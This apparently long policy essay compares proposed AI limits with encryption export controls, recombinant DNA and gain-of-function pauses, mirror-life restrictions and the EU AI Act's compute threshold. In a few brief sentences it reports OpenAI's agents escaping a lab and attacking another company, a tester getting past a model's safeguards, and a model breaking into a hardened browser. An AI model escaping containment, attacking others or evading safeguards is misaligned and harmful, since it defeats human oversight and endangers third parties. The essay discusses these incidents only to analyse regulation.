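Key length is in some ways a better legal limit than training compute. It directly measures how hard it is to find a key by trial, although a badly designed cipher can be weak even with a long key. Training compute is only a rough indicator of what a model can do. The 40-bit limit still failed, because the government wanted foreigners to have encryption that American intelligence could break but criminals could not. That was possible only while the government had far more computing power than everyone else.

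Lotus, a software company, exported a product with 64-bit keys but tried to preserve the government's advantage by attaching 24 bits of each key to the message in a form that only the National Security Agency could read. The agency then had to search only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to search all 64. Foreign governments had obvious reasons to dislike a product that made messages easier for a U.S. agency to read.

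A fixed compute threshold for AI, such as the European Union's, becomes less strict over time. But the 40-bit limit on encryption keys became more harmful to users as computers got faster, because the products it allowed became less secure. Both kinds of limit need regular revision, and the encryption rules were updated far too slowly to keep up with attackers.

### How the controls ended

The controls were also easy to get around. They covered source code on a disk but generally not on paper, so PGP's supporters exported the program as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild it. The government let exported American browsers use 128-bit encryption for banking. These browsers contained the strong encryption but used it only when a bank's website presented a special certificate. An Australian programmer soon released a free tool that unlocked it for every website.

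In January 2000 the US government dropped most of its export controls on encryption. Companies could sell encryption of any key length to most countries after a technical review, and people could publish source code online if they notified the government. Some restrictions remained, including those on exports to embargoed countries.

The weak encryption outlasted the rules that required it. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted "export-grade" keys, and that an attacker could make some modern browsers use them. Breaking one of these keys took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing.

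Criminals adopted strong encryption, as the government had predicted, but police sometimes found other ways to read their messages. In 2020, French and Dutch police hacked phones on EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and read the messages on them.

### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that does not reveal the original. He thought this was absurd because a programmer could easily build encryption out of a hash function. He wrote a program called Snuffle to show how. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper explaining it and a set of instructions in English, though it later exempted the paper.

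In May 1999 two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The majority treated source code as speech because people can read it and cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. The licence was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that Bernstein needed the government's permission to speak. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, and the encryption rules lacked the usual safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and no court could review a refusal.

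The majority did not rule on object code, the zeros and ones that a computer runs. In dissent, Judge Nelson argued that most people want encryption code for what it does, not for the ideas it expresses.

People often cite *Bernstein* for the principle that code is speech, but the opinion is not binding precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. After the government relaxed its rules, the court sent the case back to the district court in April 2000 without a new ruling. Bernstein kept challenging the remaining rules, and the litigation ended in 2003.

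The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more legal force. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction will materially reduce them. The court left it to the lower court to apply this standard to the new rules.

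That test could make an advance restriction on AI harder to defend, but a harm can be real before it happens. OpenAI's finding that Astra could break into a hardened browser is evidence of a real danger, even if no criminal has used the model that way. A prediction that some future model will escape human control is easier to dismiss as conjecture.

### Model weights and training

A trained AI model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that the training process sets automatically. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) compares them to object code because even an expert cannot read them to learn an idea. Rozenshtein borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another legal scholar. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the lock speech, since otherwise every object would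 count as speech about itself.

Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, treat sharing model weights as conduct rather than speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they think it probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss as text.

A law that stopped people from using a model at all would be harder to defend. Rozenshtein compares it to a ban on selling a video game, which could violate players' rights even though nobody reads the game's object code. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for protecting what models produce. Courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects that output. Character.AI, a chatbot company, asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss a mother's lawsuit on First Amendment grounds. The judge refused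 in 2025, and the case later settled.

A limit on training is even further from Bernstein's case. Training code is text, but running it on thousands of chips for months is an industrial activity. The Ninth Circuit majority contrasted the encryption rules with building permits. A newspaper may need a permit to build a printing plant, but the permit gives officials little opportunity to censor the newspaper. A cap on computing operations looks more like a building permit. Some states, beginning with Montana in 2025, have created a statutory right to compute, which might give developers a separate argument against a cap.

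Requiring researchers to get permission to publish their training methods would be much closer to the rule that Bernstein challenged. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow such secrecy only if the government proves a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think a licence for releasing models would probably survive a legal challenge. It would be more likely to survive with the deadlines and court review that the encryption rules lacked.

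### Taking a tool away from defenders

The dispute over exporting a defensive tool resumed on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Biden administration had created an export control on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the rule exempted most weights (*The open weight paradox*), and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

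The government acted after a tester got past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the tester's method could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws that the government already knew about.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the order placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos-class models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that programmers need these models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that they considered the order a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders.

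The signatories also described the models as "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, according to SC Media, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi 2.7, an open Chinese model, could do similar work. This weakens both the government's case and the signatories' own, since attackers and defenders alike could use those models instead. Defenders would lose the difference in capability between the best model and the next best, plus the time they spend switching. The loss is most serious when attackers can ignore the restriction, for example by using a stolen model that no bank would use.

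The argument that restrictions disarm defenders is stronger for encryption than for AI models that find software flaws, because encryption can hide a criminal's messages but cannot find a way into a bank's network. A model that finds flaws can help both attackers and defenders, and which side benefits more depends partly on how quickly companies fix those flaws. Giving defenders access first, as OpenAI plans to do with Astra's advanced cyber functions, may therefore be better than a ban or an unrestricted release.

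The legal objections to the order also resembled those made against encryption controls in the 1990s. EFF argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same speech concerns as restricting encryption. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the narrower question of whether Anthropic had exported anything, since a user who sends a prompt receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code.

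Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory, released an open model the day after the order and promised access without borders (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*). Z.ai must have trained the model earlier, so the order did not cause its development, but the order probably made the model easier to sell. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, DW reported.

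### Where AI differs from encryption

Encryption does nothing until someone uses it, whereas AI agents can act on their own, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they escaped from a laboratory and attacked another company. When the government relaxed its encryption controls, it accepted that some investigations would fail, but it could still change the law later. People who want to ban superintelligence fear a mistake that nobody could correct, and the relaxation of encryption controls does not show that they are wrong.

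Advanced AI is also much harder to produce than encryption software. Snuffle's code fills fewer than four printed pages, and no government could have stopped every programmer from writing something similar. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, and Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $725 billion in 2026. Governments can find a large data centre far more easily than a student writing a cipher, so limits on training are easier to enforce than the encryption controls were. That advantage ends once a developer publishes a model's weights, which can spread almost as easily as PGP did.

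## Pauses in genetic engineering and pathogen research

Researchers in biology have sometimes stopped their own work and then had to decide when it was safe to start again, whereas governments imposed most of the controls on nuclear technology and encryption.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the usual method. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, which is a small loop of bacterial DNA, and inserts a gene from another species. The researcher then puts the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the new gene each time it divides.

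In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described precisely:

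- making plasmids that could give bacteria a toxin or a resistance to antibiotics that they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

They feared that altered *E. coli* would spread among people and pass its new genes to other bacteria, perhaps causing more cancer. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile experiments. The deferral would last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Nobody could enforce it, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that every laboratory followed it.

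About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They still had little evidence about the hazards, so they relied mainly on containment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched the precautions to the estimated risk:

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
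|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or mammals | Gloves, inward air flow, weakened bacteria |
| High | Changes that could make an organism severely harmful | Air locks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust |

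A few experiments stayed off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, and with more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

The most original precaution was the use of weakened bacteria. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that required, for some experiments, a strain so weak that no more than about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture contains roughly a billion cells, so spilling one would leave up to about ten survivors. Spilling 10 litres would leave up to about 100,000, which helps to explain the limit on volume.

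The NIH could enforce its guidelines only by withholding funding, so the guidelines did not bind private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached the floor of either chamber. Some towns made their own rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

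### The evidence that loosened the rules

Scientists had been most worried that foreign DNA would turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that this could not happen to K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Animal tests supported this conclusion. NIH researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

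The historian Susan Wright argues that politics influenced the design of these safety tests. Grist quotes one participant at a planning meeting who said, "It’s molecular politics, not molecular biology". Others worried that testing known pathogens would send the wrong political message. Grist also reports that some test animals developed tumours. These are good reasons to let people without a stake in the research design such tests, but later experience has mostly supported the scientists' conclusion.

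In December 1978 the NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* notes that the new guidelines also suggested shifting the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. People who argue for banning superintelligence put the burden on the builder, which is similar to the position the NIH started from and moved away from as evidence accumulated. After the 1978 changes, the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months.

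### Two readings of Asilomar

On one reading, Asilomar raised an alarm over a risk that did not materialise. Berg and Singer (1995), who both helped organise the meeting, largely concede this in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. They write that the scientists who saw no risk at all now appear to have been right. Researchers had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and most such work no longer needed regulation.

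The restrictions also hindered research. The voluntary deferral lasted seven months, but the strict containment rules lasted for years. Teams trying to clone the human insulin gene needed a laboratory with the highest level of containment, and few existed. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group from Harvard took its experiment to Porton Down, a British defence laboratory, but cloned rat insulin instead because of contamination.

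Genentech, a young biotechnology company, avoided the guidelines' restrictions by making an artificial insulin gene. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the guidelines addressed the danger of unknown fragments of animal and virus DNA, so they did not cover synthetic genes. That exception was sensible, because chemists knew what their gene contained, whereas a fragment of natural DNA might include a hidden virus. But it also gave Genentech an advantage over university scientists who followed the rules.

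On the other reading, Asilomar was wise caution, because a precaution should be judged by what people knew when they took it, and in 1974 nobody knew whether the bacteria would be harmless. Berg and Singer argue that the scientists' openness also helped avert restrictive national legislation, which would have been much harder to relax than guidelines.

The second reading is a persuasive defence of the seven-month pause, but it does not show that the pause prevented a disaster. Scientists kept doing the experiments after the NIH relaxed the rules, and no disaster followed, which is evidence that most of the feared danger did not exist. The absence of disasters is weaker evidence about the most hazardous experiments, such as those with toxin genes, because laboratories did far fewer of them and took more precautions.

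### Making pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes a pathogen more deadly or easier to catch, usually to learn which natural changes might start a pandemic. By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

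In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. The pause lasted a year, until the researchers themselves lifted it in countries whose governments had settled the rules for such work, though no one had shown that the experiments had become safer. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams both published their existing results during the pause, so it delayed new experiments but did not keep the method secret.

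The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories involving anthrax and bird flu. It stopped new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals through the air. The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later allowed 10 to continue.

Officials wanted a study of the risks and benefits before they lifted the pause, but experts disagreed widely about the risks. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two American public health researchers, estimated in 2014 that a laboratory working with such a virus had about a 0.2% chance each year of infecting a worker, and that each infection had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplied together, these give each laboratory a yearly risk of causing a widespread outbreak of between 1 in 10,000 and roughly 1 in 1,000.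 Fouchier calculated that his laboratory would cause onward infection about once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, partly because Fouchier assumed that his laboratory's precautions reduced the risk much more.

A contractor's study of more than 1,000 pages did not settle the matter, but in December 2017 the government lifted the pause and had a panel review dangerous projects one by one. It did so because it had a better review procedure, not because the experiments had been proven safe. The panel examined very few projects, so critics suspected that officials were not sending it all the projects they should. In 2024 the White House announced broader reviews, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that they were narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists.

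### From review to prohibition

The 2024 rules were due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered a stricter policy. The government issued it on July 20, 2026, declaring that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance" (United States Government, 2026). In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the NIH called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

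Earlier rules mostly relied on lists of pathogens. The new federal policy on gain-of-function research covers any biological agent and restricts experiments based on their possible outcomes. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), federal money cannot support an experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, if they could seriously harm society. Less clear cases may still get funding after an independent body has weighed the risks and benefits. An institution that breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

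A rule based on outcomes covers new pathogens that aren't on any list, but researchers have to predict their results to know whether it applies. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch, who has long supported stricter controls, said officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The words "could lead to" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act raise the same difficulty. It is less serious in pathogen research because a scientist who guesses wrong usually loses a grant rather than going to prison.

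The drawbacks of this policy are easier to see than those of the earlier pauses. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can usually treat. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) warned that the policy would weaken the US's ability to respond to outbreaks.

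The policy also leaves large gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), published before the new policy, explains that privately funded research mostly falls outside federal oversight unless it uses certain listed pathogens. Extending the prohibition to private laboratories would take an act of Congress. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) notes that purely computational work remains generally permitted, so a funded scientist may design a dangerous virus on a computer but not make it. The prohibition has no end date and no stated test for lifting it.

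### Mirror life

A footnote extends the prohibition to mirror organisms, which do not exist. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each important molecule. Proteins, for example, consist mostly of left-handed amino acids. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite form.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Several had previously hoped to make such organisms themselves. They published a 299-page technical report on how the harm might occur:

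1. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium.
2. The viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it.
3. It would find fewer nutrients it could use, but some nutrients have no handedness, and engineers could modify it to use others.
4. It could therefore multiply in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

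No one has observed any of this in a whole organism. British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report. The case is therefore less certain than the warning may suggest, though it is based on well-established biology and experiments with mirror molecules.

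Scientists have time to resolve some of these doubts. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports the warning's estimate that mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the people who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, although some laboratories have described a mirror cell as a goal.

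The response to mirror life has been unusually quick for a technology that does not yet exist. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and ECOticias reports that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, refused to fund work aimed at making them. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. By September 2026 no government had banned its creation by law, so the American rule remained a condition on federal funding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, then moving to stronger government action.

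So far the restriction has held back little useful research, because scientists can still make mirror molecules, some of which may become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. More research will be lost if governments also restrict the tools that could help make mirror bacteria. Sebastian Oehm, a synthetic biologist quoted in Roberts's *Mirror Microbes*, says researchers develop many of these tools for other purposes. The hardest case may be a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins. It could produce mirror proteins for medicine, but a mirror bacterium would also need one. Banning the ribosome would widen the safety margin but sacrifice more useful research, and lawmakers face the same choice with the precursors to superintelligence.

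### What evidence should end a pause

Berg and Singer recommend rules that change as scientists learn. That approach worked for recombinant DNA because researchers could learn from small experiments that were unlikely to cause a disaster, and they could have stopped if one mouse had become ill.

In a 2026 strategy for the think tank RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues reject this approach for mirror life. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises their argument that there may be few reliable warning signs and that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. They are right that nobody should create a mirror bacterium to find out whether it is safe. But researchers can expose human immune cells to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce, and see whether the cells react. They can also test whether the enzymes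 that destroy ordinary bacteria can break down mirror versions of bacterial components. The case for the pause would be weaker if the immune cells responded strongly and stronger if they did not respond at all.

Such tests would not show how a whole organism would behave. Still, a useful condition for ending a pause specifies in advance both a test and the result required. The 1974 letter came fairly close, because it gave two separate grounds for resuming work. The 2012 pause did not, and it ended once officials had settled their procedures. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the prohibition, but does not specify what evidence should produce that consensus. Supporters could improve this condition by specifying, for example, how often a system must obey a shutdown command when disobeying would help it finish its task.

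The people who judge the evidence also need some independence. Scientists who want to resume their experiments have an interest in reassuring results, and officials who ordered a pause may not want to admit that it was unnecessary. In 1978 the NIH reserved at least six of the 25 voting seats on its advisory committee for people with expertise in fields such as law, ethics and public health. AI developers, by contrast, decided for themselves when to end their 2026 pauses.

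### Which of these conditions AI meets

The 1974 deferral succeeded partly because the people who announced it could do the experiments themselves. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique. Most laboratories also depended on public grants, so ignoring the leaders of the field could have cost them funding. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, but they rely on private money and compete with one another. No leading AI laboratory paused after a 2023 open letter called for it.

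Scientists had identified a specific way that harm could occur, which helped them decide what to restrict and what to test. This is also possible for some AI dangers, such as hacking, where testers can measure how well a model finds and exploits security flaws. More of the steps by which greater general intelligence might lead to a permanent loss of human control are disputed, and it is harder to say which experiment would show that one of them is wrong.

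AI partly meets the condition about safe experiments. Researchers can study small models cheaply, just as biologists studied K-12. But K-12 was a good substitute because laboratories were going to keep using it, whereas developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Finding that a small model is harmless is therefore weak evidence that a much larger one will be. The tests may also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from one. AI is still easier to study than mirror life, because today's systems already show some of the behaviour that people fear in later ones.

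AI does not meet the condition about commercial pressure. When Berg and his colleagues wrote their letter, recombinant DNA had no practical application. Two years later Genentech had $100,000 in venture capital and was looking for a method that the guidelines did not cover. The AI industry already has far more money at stake, so a voluntary pause would require AI companies to give up much more than Berg asked of his colleagues. There is no mirror life industry to resist a ban, which is a good reason to agree on the limits before one develops.

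## The European Union's computing threshold

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates both the uses of AI and the models themselves. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It also covers general-purpose models and puts extra duties on companies whose models pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

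A developer that passes the EU's computing threshold must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, and manage the model's risks, but no level of capability is illegal in itself. Sanders and Casar chose nearly the same threshold for their American bill, under which passing it would halt development.

### How a model comes under the rules

Only a general-purpose model can be classed as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or can make images or video from text. The Commission exempts narrow models, such as chess programs and weather models, however much computing they used.

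| Training compute | Usual position of a model that generates language |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ | Not general-purpose |
| 10²³ to 10²⁵ | Developer documents the model, adopts a copyright policy and summarises the training data |
| Above 10²⁵ | Developer also notifies the Commission and manages systemic risks |

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the 10²⁵ threshold is presumed to have them.

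This definition is relative, and the Commission confirms that it does not refer to a fixed level of ability. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear, but its developer can then argue more strongly that it is no longer among the most advanced. The definition therefore suits unfamiliar dangers from the most advanced models better than known dangers that stay the same size.

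The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The main criteria, listed in Recital 111 of the Act's explanatory preamble, include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a large effect on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

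DeepSeek-V3 is below the threshold, but the Commission could still apply the systemic-risk rules to it by designating it. Designation partly compensates for a badly placed threshold, but the Commission has to notice the model first, whereas developers of models above the threshold must identify themselves.

### Notice and rebuttal

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. Companies reserve computing power long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before it is trained. Barnett wants governments to act at that point, but notifying the Commission does not stop the training run.

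The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It has the burden of proof, and the Commission expects evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the developer is free of those duties from the day the Commission tells it, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

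A company's most promising argument for escaping the rules is that its model is not very capable. For example, if a training run used 2 × 10²⁵ operations but went badly, the company would have to document for the Commission that the resulting model was mediocre.

A developer cannot exempt a model by pointing to its safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, could not exempt GPT-6 Astra on the ground that it refuses most requests for help with hacking. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, and that the safeguards are part of how the developer must manage those risks. This is sensible because people can undo safeguards.

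### What the developer must do

Article 55 sets four duties for a developer whose model poses systemic risk:

- test the model by current methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
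- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

Developers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate. Companies that give their models away under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Act does not specify how small the remaining risk must be, so two careful developers could find similar dangers in similar models, disagree about whether to release them, and both claim to have met their duties. The Commission can settle such a case by restricting a model's sale, so it can in effect ban a particular model without a general rule against its capabilities.

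### Estimating a training run

Developers usually estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. For most language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes

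6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is 3.6 times the threshold. The model would reach the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through its training.

The guidelines also describe a hardware-based estimate, which is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. If 16,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they need about 65 days for this training run. An inspector could compare the two estimates and ask about any large difference.

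When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters, because the skipped ones require no computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Counting all the parameters would wrongly give about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

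The result also gives little information about the kind of model the developer has built. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens takes the same 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations as training the larger one above, though the smaller model costs about a quarter as much to run. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily.

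### How the threshold ages

The computing needed for a given capability keeps falling. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ operations takes 10²⁵ / gᵗ after t years. With the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, it takes about 4 × 10²³ after three years, well below the threshold.

Estimates of g vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

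| Assumed rate | Yearly improvement | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of Ho and colleagues' range | 1.8 times | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Scher and colleagues' figure | 3 times | 4 × 10²³ |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 2 × 10²³ |
| Fast end of Ho and colleagues' range | 5.3 times | 7 × 10²² |

The slow and fast ends of the range differ by a factor of about 25. At the fast end, a model released three years later could match the first models over the threshold with less than 10²³ floating-point operations of training, and the Commission would not normally treat a model that small as general-purpose.

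These rates may not apply equally to all models. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured progress came from methods that help large models far more than they help small ones. If so, small models have improved more slowly than the rates in the table imply, and the threshold will take longer to become outdated.

Computing has become cheaper, so more developers are training models that exceed the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, including some that were no longer among the most advanced.

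A fixed threshold can therefore become both too lenient and too strict. It can exempt new models that are as capable as the ones legislators worried about in 2024, while covering others that are no longer among the most advanced. Regulators who want to cover only the most advanced models have reason to raise the threshold, while those who fear a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, have reason to lower it. The Act's relative definition supports raising it. But a higher threshold would be reassuring only if older capabilities became harmless as newer ones appeared, for example because defenders had caught up.

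The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. Recital 111 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold, and calls for benchmarks to supplement it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which includes that year's amendments to other parts of the Act.

### Computing that the threshold does not count

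Under Recital 111, the Act's total includes computing used for the first large training run, fine-tuning, and generating artificial training data, as long as the work aims to improve the model before deployment. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by moving most of its training to a later stage.

The total does not include the computing used to run the finished model. Many newer models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better with more time. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first writes a million tokens of working, it needs about 8 × 10¹⁷, a thousand times as many, but its official total stays the same.

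In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that this shift made the Act's threshold confusing soon after legislators added it. They had first tried to regulate finished systems, then added rules for general-purpose models when those became important, and then developers changed their methods again. Leicht is offering an opinion rather than a measurement, and he somewhat understates what the Act counts. The threshold's omission does the most damage for models below it, because developers must test models above it anyway, and testers can give those models plenty of time to reason.

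Modifications by other companies create another gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵. Another company could therefore use 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train it further without taking on those duties, even though that exceeds the threshold for a new model.

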